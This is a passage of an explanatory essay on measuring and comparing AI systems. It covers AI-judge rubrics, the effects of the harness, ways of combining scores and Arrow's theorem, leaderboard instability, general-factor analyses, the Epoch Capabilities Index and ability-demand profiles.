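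To test whether a better rubric could prevent this, Quinn and colleagues used 173 records of a small AI model (7 billion parameters) handling customer-service requests and 160 records of it shopping online. They knew the true result of each task because a program had compared the final database with the correct one in customer service and checked how well the product matched the request in shopping. The same model also served as the judge.

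A program then revised the rubric repeatedly to make the judge's verdicts agree better with the true results. Quinn and colleagues tested the final rubric on tasks that weren't used to develop it, and compared it with a generic rubric written by hand. The judge didn't have access to the true results during this test.

The judge passed 17.3% of the failed customer-service attempts with the generic rubric and 11.5% with the revised one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The entire difference comes from three attempts that the judge passed with the generic rubric and correctly failed with the revised one. If the two rubrics were equally good, three differences would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this could easily be luck.

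The shopping results were mixed. The revised rubric ranked the purchases slightly more accurately than the generic rubric, with a correlation of 0.41 with the true ranking compared with 0.37. But the generic rubric's scores were closer to the true scores by an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which rubric is better therefore depends on whether the developer needs a ranking or a score.

The study shows how testers can check an AI judge, but only for tasks where a database or another record shows the correct answer. For a condolence letter, they can only compare the judge with people. Some recent evidence suggests AI judges are still weaker at this kind of work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot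 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

### The same model with different software

Even with perfect scoring, a model's score depends on the harness, including the tools and memory it gives the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing *context*, the information a model can take into account at one time.

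Both tests used the same model, so the 37-point difference does not measure progress between models. It is larger than the roughly 33-point gap between Astra's score on the standard harness and Claude Opus 5's score in July. A developer who compared an old model on the standard harness with a new one on a custom harness could easily mistake an improvement in the harness for an improvement in the model.

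But a change to the tools or memory can improve the system for users without improving the model, provided that the tested harness is the one people will use. Customers who receive the new context features with the model get a system that is better at these games. They gain nothing if the features exist only in the test.

It is not always possible to credit a gain to one part, because a model and a harness can suit each other well or badly. Suppose a developer tests two models with two harnesses:

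| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 |

B scores higher than A with the old harness but lower with the new one. A developer who replaced A and the old harness at once would see the score rise from 40 to 70 and might keep both changes. Only testing all four combinations would show that A with the new harness scores 75.

Using one harness for every model makes the conditions equal, but a harness that suits one model can lower another's score. METR instead tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and corrects faults unrelated to the model's ability. This probably gives a better idea of what each model can do, though a model may then score higher because the testers found a better setup for it.

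Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't reveal how their systems work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, results for the model alone wouldn't show how the system performs in use. This argument is convincing for choosing between two products.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems makes it harder to know which ability has improved. They compare it to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. A system that can search the web might answer every question in a history test without remembering any history. Giving the human comparison group the same access would be fairer, but the test would then measure how well everyone searches. If the developer wants to know whether the new version remembers more history,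 both versions have to take the test without the web, even if no customer will use them that way.

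## Combining many scores into one verdict

Once testers have scored every skill, they need a rule for combining the scores to decide which version is better, and sensible rules can give different results for the same scores. In the four-skill example, version A scored 50 on every skill. Version B scored 90 on proofs, 80 on programming, 40 on reading a conversation and 10 on memory.

### Three kinds of average

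The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and, for four scores, takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, which for B is 4 ÷ (1/90 + 1/80 + 1/40 + 1/10).

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 55 | B |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 41 | A |
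| Harmonic mean | 50 | 27 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, memory counted twice | 50 | 46 | A |

The rules differ in how much a strength can make up for a weakness, and each suits a different kind of use. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one skill cancels a point lost on any other. This makes sense when each job needs only one skill. For example, if the scores are percentages of tasks completed and a customer has 25 tasks of each kind, A completes 50 of the 100 tasks and B completes 55.

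With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. The geometric mean suits jobs that need every skill at once. Suppose a job has four parts, one for each skill, and fails if any part fails. If the parts succeed or fail independently, A completes about 6% of these jobs (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and B completes about 3% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1).

The harmonic mean depends even more on the lowest score, and it is the right average for speeds. If the scores were tasks finished per day, A would finish 100 tasks of each kind in 8 days. B would take about 15 days, 10 of them on the memory tasks.

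The geometric mean also solves part of the problem with units. On the harder memory test imagined earlier, A scored 20 and B scored 4. Switching to that test would increase B's lead on the arithmetic mean from 5 points to 11, although neither version had changed. B's geometric mean would still be 82% of A's, because multiplying everyone's memory score by the same number changes everyone's geometric mean by the same proportion. The geometric mean doesn't help if the harder test takes the same number of points away from everyone.

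The last row of the table shows how easily a developer can weight skills by accident. A developer who runs two memory tests and one test of each other skill, then averages all five results, gives memory twice the weight of any other skill without deciding that it matters more.

### Fourati's average of averages

All three means belong to one family, the *generalised mean*. For scores s₁ to sₙ it is

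M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score. B beats A when p is above about 0.6 and loses when p is below that.

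In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires competence in every essential ability. He points out that people's reasoning depends on working memory, and the weakest component often limits a complex machine. He considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and very low values of p too harsh, so he averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, A scores 50 and B about 41.

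He applied the measure to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every domain here, so no choice of p in the generalised mean could put GPT-4 ahead. The choice does affect how far GPT-5 seems to be from 100%.

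GPT-5's low figures come mostly from its score of zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces zeros with a constant, 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recalculating GPT-5's results from the published domain scores, which average 57% rather than 58%, shows how much they depend on this constant.

| Floor | Geometric mean | Average over p |
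|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 24% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. But Hendrycks and colleagues score each domain in whole points out of 10, so their tests can't detect anything close to a millionth of full competence. A floor of 0.01 would be easier to defend, and it more than doubles GPT-5's geometric mean.

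The small floor would also lead a developer who trusted the geometric mean to work on almost nothing but memory until the storage score reached 1%. If GPT-5 had full marks in the other nine domains but still scored zero for storage, its geometric mean would be only 25%. If it instead kept its actual scores in those nine domains and raised storage from zero to 1%, its geometric mean would be 39%.

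The average over p changes less with the floor, but it depends on the range of p. With the original floor, GPT-5 scores almost nothing for most values of p below 0. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%, nearly twice the published figure. Fourati's reasons for a moderate range are sensible, but they don't determine where the range should end.

He also compares his results with scores on hard benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a difficult set of reasoning tasks. These matches are weak support for his measure, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. If the puzzles had been easier, the scores would no longer have matched, but his measure would have been no worse.

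A stricter mean, such as the geometric mean, can reveal a weakness that the arithmetic mean hides. Fourati lists several models' scores on 17 benchmarks from a Google report. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3). The reversal comes from a single benchmark for understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. Customers who want help with mathematics can ignore that benchmark, but it probably matters to those who want the system to operate a computer.

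### One vote per skill

Voting avoids the problem of units. Each skill counts as one vote for the version that does better on it, by any margin. A and B tie because each does better on two skills.

Ignoring the size of a difference can be dangerous over a series of updates. Suppose a developer accepts any update that improves two of three skills.

| | Proofs | Conversation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
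| Original version | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After the first update | 51 | 51 | 30 |
| After the second | 52 | 31 | 31 |
| After the third | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Every update wins its vote by two to one, and the final version is much worse than the original at everything.

Votes can also go round in a circle. Suppose three versions, X, Y and Z, come in this order on three skills:

| Skill | Best | Second | Worst |
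|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | X | Y | Z |
| Conversation | Y | Z | X |
| Memory | Z | X | Y |

Version X beats version Y on proofs and memory, Y beats Z on proofs and conversation, and Z beats X on conversation and memory. Whichever version the developer chooses, another one beats it on two of the three skills.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with three older models, using accuracy, speed and answer length in place of the three skills. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched many sets of three criteria and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because the search was so broad, this shows only how easy it is to find a cycle,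 and most individual comparisons didn't contain one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. For AI systems, his theorem concerns rules that use only the order of the versions on each skill. If there are at least three versions and a finite number of skills, at least two, no such rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

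- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of orders.
- *Social ordering*: the result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and contains no cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: if X is better than Y on every skill, X ranks above Y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of X and Y in the result depends only on their order on each skill, and not on how any other version did.
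- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single skill that always decides, so that whichever version is better on it ranks higher whatever happens on the others.

Every leaderboard that uses only rankings must therefore break at least one condition. Deciding each pair by majority vote breaks social ordering when the majority preferences form a cycle. Ranking all systems by a single benchmark makes that benchmark a dictator. Many leaderboards break independence by ranking models by their *mean win rate*, the average share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins.

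Arrow's theorem requires at least three versions, so it doesn't explain why A and B are hard to compare. With only two, a majority vote that allows ties meets all five conditions. The difficulty is that the vote ignores how much B lost on memory. The theorem matters when a developer has several candidates to choose from, or wants a lasting ranking that new versions can be added to.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that the theorem also doesn't cover averages of scores, which use the size of each difference. Adding a third version can't change which of two versions has the higher average. But the scores must be in comparable units, and one skill can dominate the average. If programming scores range from 10 to 90 and all other scores differ by a point or two, the ranking by average will be almost the same as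 the ranking by programming.

### How a new model can reorder the old ones

Zhang and Hardt use an example with nine tasks and three models to show that mean win rates violate independence. They then add a fourth model without changing the order of the first three on any task.

| Number of tasks | Order with three models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
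| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first models 1 and 2 tie, with 10 wins each over the other models. Then a new model is added, and model 2 beats it on all nine tasks while model 1 beats it on only six. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, which doesn't affect the order). Adding the new model has put model 2 ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about how models 1 and 2 compare.

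Adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of real models already in it. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of answer. Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added a version of Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

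Some voting rules suffer from this less than others. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) offer eight rules for ranking AI systems and test five of them on two older suites of language tests. On one suite, GLUE, they started with two of the 30 systems, chosen at random, added the others one by one and counted how often the order of the first two changed. With the arithmetic mean, it never changed. It changed about three times on average under the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a system beats by majority vote and subtracts the number that beat it. Under the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place on a task, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, it changed about nine times.

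Three of the five voting rules also produced a different winner from the arithmetic mean on SuperGLUE, a harder suite with 22 systems. On GLUE, the winner stayed the same, but the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places. It came second under the Dowdall rule and a rule that counts only first places, because people scored highest on several tasks.

The rule for combining scores may also affect how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) derives how many datasets a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a leaderboard under the mean, the median, the mean win rate and pairwise majority voting.

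### Why broader tests give less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how stable the rankings of real benchmarks are. Their measure of *diversity* is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the orders have nothing in common. *Sensitivity* measures how much the overall ranking can shift after a change to the benchmark that should make no difference.

For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt altered tasks by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on a task closer together but shouldn't change their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They used a computer search to find the alterations that would change the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then searched for the weaker models whose addition would change that ranking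 most.

Among seven benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96. The correlation was 0.61 among eleven benchmarks that use win rates, where missing scores made diversity harder to measure.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six very different tasks, scored 0.82 for diversity, and the search reversed 54% of model pairs. GLUE, whose tasks are more alike, scored 0.16, and the search reversed only 11% of pairs. These are extreme cases, because the search could make nearly all of a task's answers random. But even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay correct, it could reverse 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model by almost half the length of the ranking.

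If every task ranks the models in the same order, any set of weights gives the same overall ranking. The more the order varies between tasks, the more the weights matter. A test of all human skills should be as diverse as possible, so we should expect its ranking to be unusually sensitive to the weights. Fixing the weights and the list of models in advance would make the ranking reproducible, but other equally reasonable weights could still reverse it.

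### When the rankings agree enough

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of orders, and real systems may never produce the combinations that cause trouble. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking by majority vote. They describe three:

- *Single-peaked*: one can arrange the models in a line so that on each criterion performance is best at one point and gets worse in both directions from there.
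- *Group-separable*: in any set of three or more models, some of them are all above or all below the rest on every criterion.
- *Distance-restricted*: any two criteria disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

With any of these patterns, majority voting gives a ranking without cycles and meets Arrow's other conditions. The first two patterns also require an odd number of criteria.

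Gordienko and colleagues tested how common the patterns are across 3,486 combinations of models and criteria on MMLU. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of these combinations. When every criterion was a version of accuracy, the models were single-peaked in all subjects in 99% of combinations, but these criteria differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow in an answer. When the criteria included speed or length, the figure fell to 33%.

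They also tested older kinds of machine-learning programs on two other collections of datasets, PMLB and OpenML. The next table uses three criteria for each: accuracy, speed and length for MMLU; accuracy and two kinds of robustness for PMLB; and accuracy and two measures of computing time for OpenML.

| Collection | At least one pattern held | Majority voting gave a full ranking | One system beat all others |
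|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

So majority voting often works even when none of the patterns holds. When it doesn't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one system still beats all the others. If none does, they take the smallest group of systems that all beat every system outside it. On OpenML this gave a shortlist for 18 of the 19 datasets without a winner.

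These results are encouraging for small comparisons but less informative about a general criterion, because the patterns become rarer as the number of models or criteria grows. With three criteria, the rankings were single-peaked in 93% of cases for three models but only 23% for nine. A comparison across hundreds of skills would probably fit none of the patterns unless most skills rose and fell together.

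A consistent ranking can also be a bad one. In one example, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 answer questions about human ageing. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 86% of answers correct, but majority voting ranked it last. GPT-3.5 got only 76% right and still ranked above it, because its answers were 0.09 seconds faster and about a hundredth of a byte shorter on average. The vote has no cycles and satisfies every condition except universal domain, but few customers would give up ten percentage points of accuracy for such small gains in speed and length.

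### Publishing the scores without a verdict

A developer can avoid these problems by not combining the scores at all. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose a profile of ten percentiles with no total. Readers can then apply their own weights, which they couldn't do with a single number. This works well for ten faculties, but few people could make sense of a profile with 500 entries.

A *partial order* is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) use partial orders to compare methods for training AI models. On each test problem, they rank one method above another only if it dominates the other across the criteria. They then describe how the partial orders vary across problems, instead of merging them. When they compared three methods on eight problems, the most unusual result came from training an older type of network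 on *War and Peace*, where the simplest method beat its two refinements.

A developer who compared versions A and B of an AI system on accuracy, speed and cost could report that B was better on 60 skills, worse on 15 and impossible to rank on 25. These counts show how widespread the trade-offs are, but not how large.

In the benchmark scores that Fourati lists, Google's Gemini 3 Pro dominates its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beating it on all 17 benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on 16 and lost on the other by a tenth of a point, so a strict partial order leaves those two models unranked, like A and B.

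A developer could also publish a separate ranking for each kind of user. Rofin and colleagues' software lets people group the tasks and give each group the same total weight, so that a suite with three reasoning tests and one memory test doesn't give reasoning extra weight by accident. It can also rank the systems within each group and then combine those rankings. For A and B, the developer could go further and publish the condition worked out earlier, that B has the higher arithmetic mean as long as memory gets less than a third of the weight and the other skills share the rest equally. That is more useful than "55 against 50" if readers know roughly how much memory matters to them.

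None of these reports settles whether a developer should replace A with B, and keeping A is also a decision. A developer who kept the current version unless a new one dominated it would reject a version that scored 99, 99, 99 and 49, because of a single lost point on memory. The outcome would also depend on order, since whichever of A and B came first would stay. The opposite policy, to accept any version that the current one doesn't dominate, would let the developer switch between A and B indefinitely. Both policies are combining rules, and probably worse than one chosen on purpose.

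OpenAI's promise to block a release over faults such as deception is a more practical compromise. It sets a minimum for a few qualities and leaves the rest to judgement. But somebody still has to choose which qualities get a minimum and how high to set it.

Sometimes a developer can keep both versions and send each request to the one that handles it better. If the sorting worked perfectly, the combined system would score 90, 80, 50 and 50, which dominates both A and B. But sorting can't help with a request that needs the strengths of both versions at once. A customer who wants a difficult program written according to last week's instructions would have to choose between a version that programs well but has probably forgotten the instructions and one that is more likely to remember them but programs worse.

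## Whether a few tests can stand for all skills

Most of the difficulties so far arise because a change can improve one skill and damage another. They would matter much less if most skills rose and fell together. A developer could then test 20 skills and predict the results for the other 480. Nobody would need to write a test for negotiation or agree on its weight, because a version that did better on the 20 would almost always negotiate better too. Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models alike also gave more stable overall rankings, which supports the point about weights. The idea that skills rise and fall together comes from psychology, and Yampolskiy relied on it when he proposed measuring general intelligence instead of separate skills.

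### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a single general ability, which he called g. The invented correlations below follow the same pattern.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
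| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Word lists | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

If a single factor accounts for all these correlations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *loadings*, which are their correlations with the factor. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for shape puzzles and 0.6 for word lists. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for vocabulary, 36% for word lists and 57.5% on average across the four tests.

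In this example, a vocabulary test is therefore a good guide to the general factor but a poor one to memory for word lists, because a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation.

Finding a general factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists. Dhar and colleagues trace this argument to a dispute between Spearman and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who thought that many small abilities could produce the same correlations. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6. Factor analysis will find a strong general factor even though no single ability produces it.

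The general factor is also easy to confuse with *generality*, a measure that Dhar and colleagues took from 2021 work by José Hernández-Orallo and others. Generality describes how evenly one system performs, based on how its success changes as tasks get harder. A general factor exists only across a group of systems. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. Suppose three AI models score 10, 20 and 30 on memory and 60, 70 and 80 on proofs. The two skills correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variation, yet every model is far worse at memory than at proofs.

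### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. In early work in 2023, Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single general factor. The result can depend on which models and benchmarks a study includes, and studies vary widely in size. Krakauer analysed 39 models and 14 benchmarks, whereas *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to separate real differences in ability from measurement noise.

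Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis. This method first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its largest benchmark weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model that scored high on this component therefore tended to do well at science, programming and mathematics. Epoch compared the remaining components with those from random data of the same shape. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce, and the rest were consistent with noise.

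The second component gave positive weights to tests of office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of understanding videos and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Many models had never been tested on some of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more orderly than it was.

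In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But if every pair correlates at 0.68 because of a single factor, one benchmark predicts only about 46% of the variation in another. Ten benchmarks together predict about 65%, and even an unlimited number couldn't predict more than 68%, because the rest is specific to the skill the developer wants to predict.

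Even these figures probably overstate how well a few tests can stand for all skills when comparing two versions of the same model. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses this shared variation to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there, though Epoch owns and runs the index.

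The index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare the other two. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the same kind of curve that METR uses for time horizons, except that METR measures difficulty by the time a person needs.

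A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or about 72%. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

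The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among 147 models by ECI when Google released it in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists its ECI as 153. It now ranks 55th of 240, and the best model has reached 173. That 20-point gain equals the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The next table compares the index with some of the scores on the same page. The predictions for ARC-AGI-1 come from the formula above.

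| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 145 | 148 | 153 |
| ARC-AGI-1, predicted | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| ARC-AGI-1, actual | 41% | 64% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85% | 82% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| GDPval (office work) | 23% | 43% | 40% |

The index predicts these scores fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest ECI and scores highest on three of the four benchmarks, and the predictions are within about eight points of the actual scores, though Epoch also used ARC-AGI scores to calculate the index. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly twice as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro at office work and slightly worse at science, and nobody could have predicted either result from the three-point difference in their ECIs. Claude also did slightly better at office work than Gemini 3 Pro, although its ECI was five points lower.

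Ho and colleagues tested the fit more systematically, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

The capability estimates were also used to predict METR's time horizons. The relationship was fitted on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that many tests can predict a measurement better than one test can. It is weaker evidence about less technical skills, such as calming an angry customer, because METR's tasks and many of the benchmarks are mostly technical.

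Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model and say they used one for simplicity. They also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Choosing benchmarks therefore still means choosing weights, even though the computer estimates the slopes and difficulties.

Besides its overall Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model has an ECI of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

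### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Another way to predict performance on untested tasks is to rate what each task requires. Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Experts write a scale for each ability, and an AI model uses the scales to rate existing benchmark questions. Testers can then find how demanding a question must be before a system starts to fail.

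*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a high jumper to explain why a test score means little unless we know how hard the test was. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps doesn't help much unless we know how high the bar was. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three, even if she has never tried.

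Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities, such as planning, working memory and recognising emotions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rated how much each of nearly 20,000 benchmark questions needed each ability, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a very high level). Their ratings for attention and for remembering to do something later differed so much that the researchers dropped both abilities. They combined the remaining 16 into eight groups, because questions that needed one ability often needed several others.

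Their formula compares a system's level on each ability with the question's demand. Suppose a question needs planning at level 3 and language at level 1, and a system has level 2 for planning and level 4 for language. It falls short by one level on planning and has three to spare on language. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the average margin would be +1, and the chance of success would be 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. Prunty and colleagues give more influence to the weakest ability:

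z = −ln((e^1 + e^(−3)) / 2) = −0.32.

This lowers the chance of success to 42%. Both figures leave out a constant in the formula that adjusts for the overall difficulty of the questions.

The method was applied to six models from Google and OpenAI. All six were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the others in planning, but the models differed less in knowledge and language.

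To connect these profiles to jobs, Prunty and colleagues used questionnaires from 410 employees in six types of work. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included coding, checking and building rapport. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The researchers then took a geometric mean of each model's ability scores, weighted by these points.

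Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. This is weaker evidence than it appears that a few abilities can stand for many skills, because the result comes partly from the questionnaire. Employees gave similar weights to planning, knowledge, memory and language in nearly every activity, so the ranking could not change much. It changed most for social activities. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, rose to third place for building rapport.

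These scores also don't measure the chance that a system will succeed. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the job requires. Arithmetic is important to a cashier, but the sums are easy. A system that is excellent at arithmetic gets a higher score for this job, even though a calculator would be enough.

Prunty and colleagues checked the method by inventing 20 systems with known abilities, simulating their answers and estimating the abilities from those answers. The estimates were close to the originals. But they used the same formula to simulate the answers and to estimate the abilities, so this doesn't show that real systems follow it. They also note that employees describe what a job demands of people, while an AI system may do the same work in a different way.

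Rating demands still has an advantage over relying on correlations, because it gives a reason for each prediction. If a new version improves at planning, a developer can predict which untested tasks should improve and then check some of them. This works only for the listed abilities and the difficulty levels the questions cover. None of the eight groups reached level 5 on any question, and the questions mostly used text, so the profiles can't show how a system would handle a very demanding task or one that depends on seeing and touching things.

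### From many models to one update

Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better sound systems, so the quality of a car's sound system allows a reasonable guess about its brakes. But the two go together only because the manufacturer chose to spend more on both, so fitting a better sound system doesn't make the car stop any sooner.

Correlations between AI skills could arise in the same way. Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, as test scores would under Spearman's and Thomson's explanations.

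If an update improved an AI system's mathematics, that would be good evidence of a gain in tutoring in the deep world, but in the contingent world it might only show that the developer had bought more mathematics problems for training. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. This spending would make less sense if improvement in one field spread easily to the others, although developers might still pay for specialised data that also helped elsewhere.

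Both explanations could be partly right. Larger models trained on more text have generally improved at many tasks together, which fits the deep explanation. Later training on one kind of work may have much narrower effects. A correlation across several years of models reflects both kinds of change, so a developer can't use it to determine which kind they have made.

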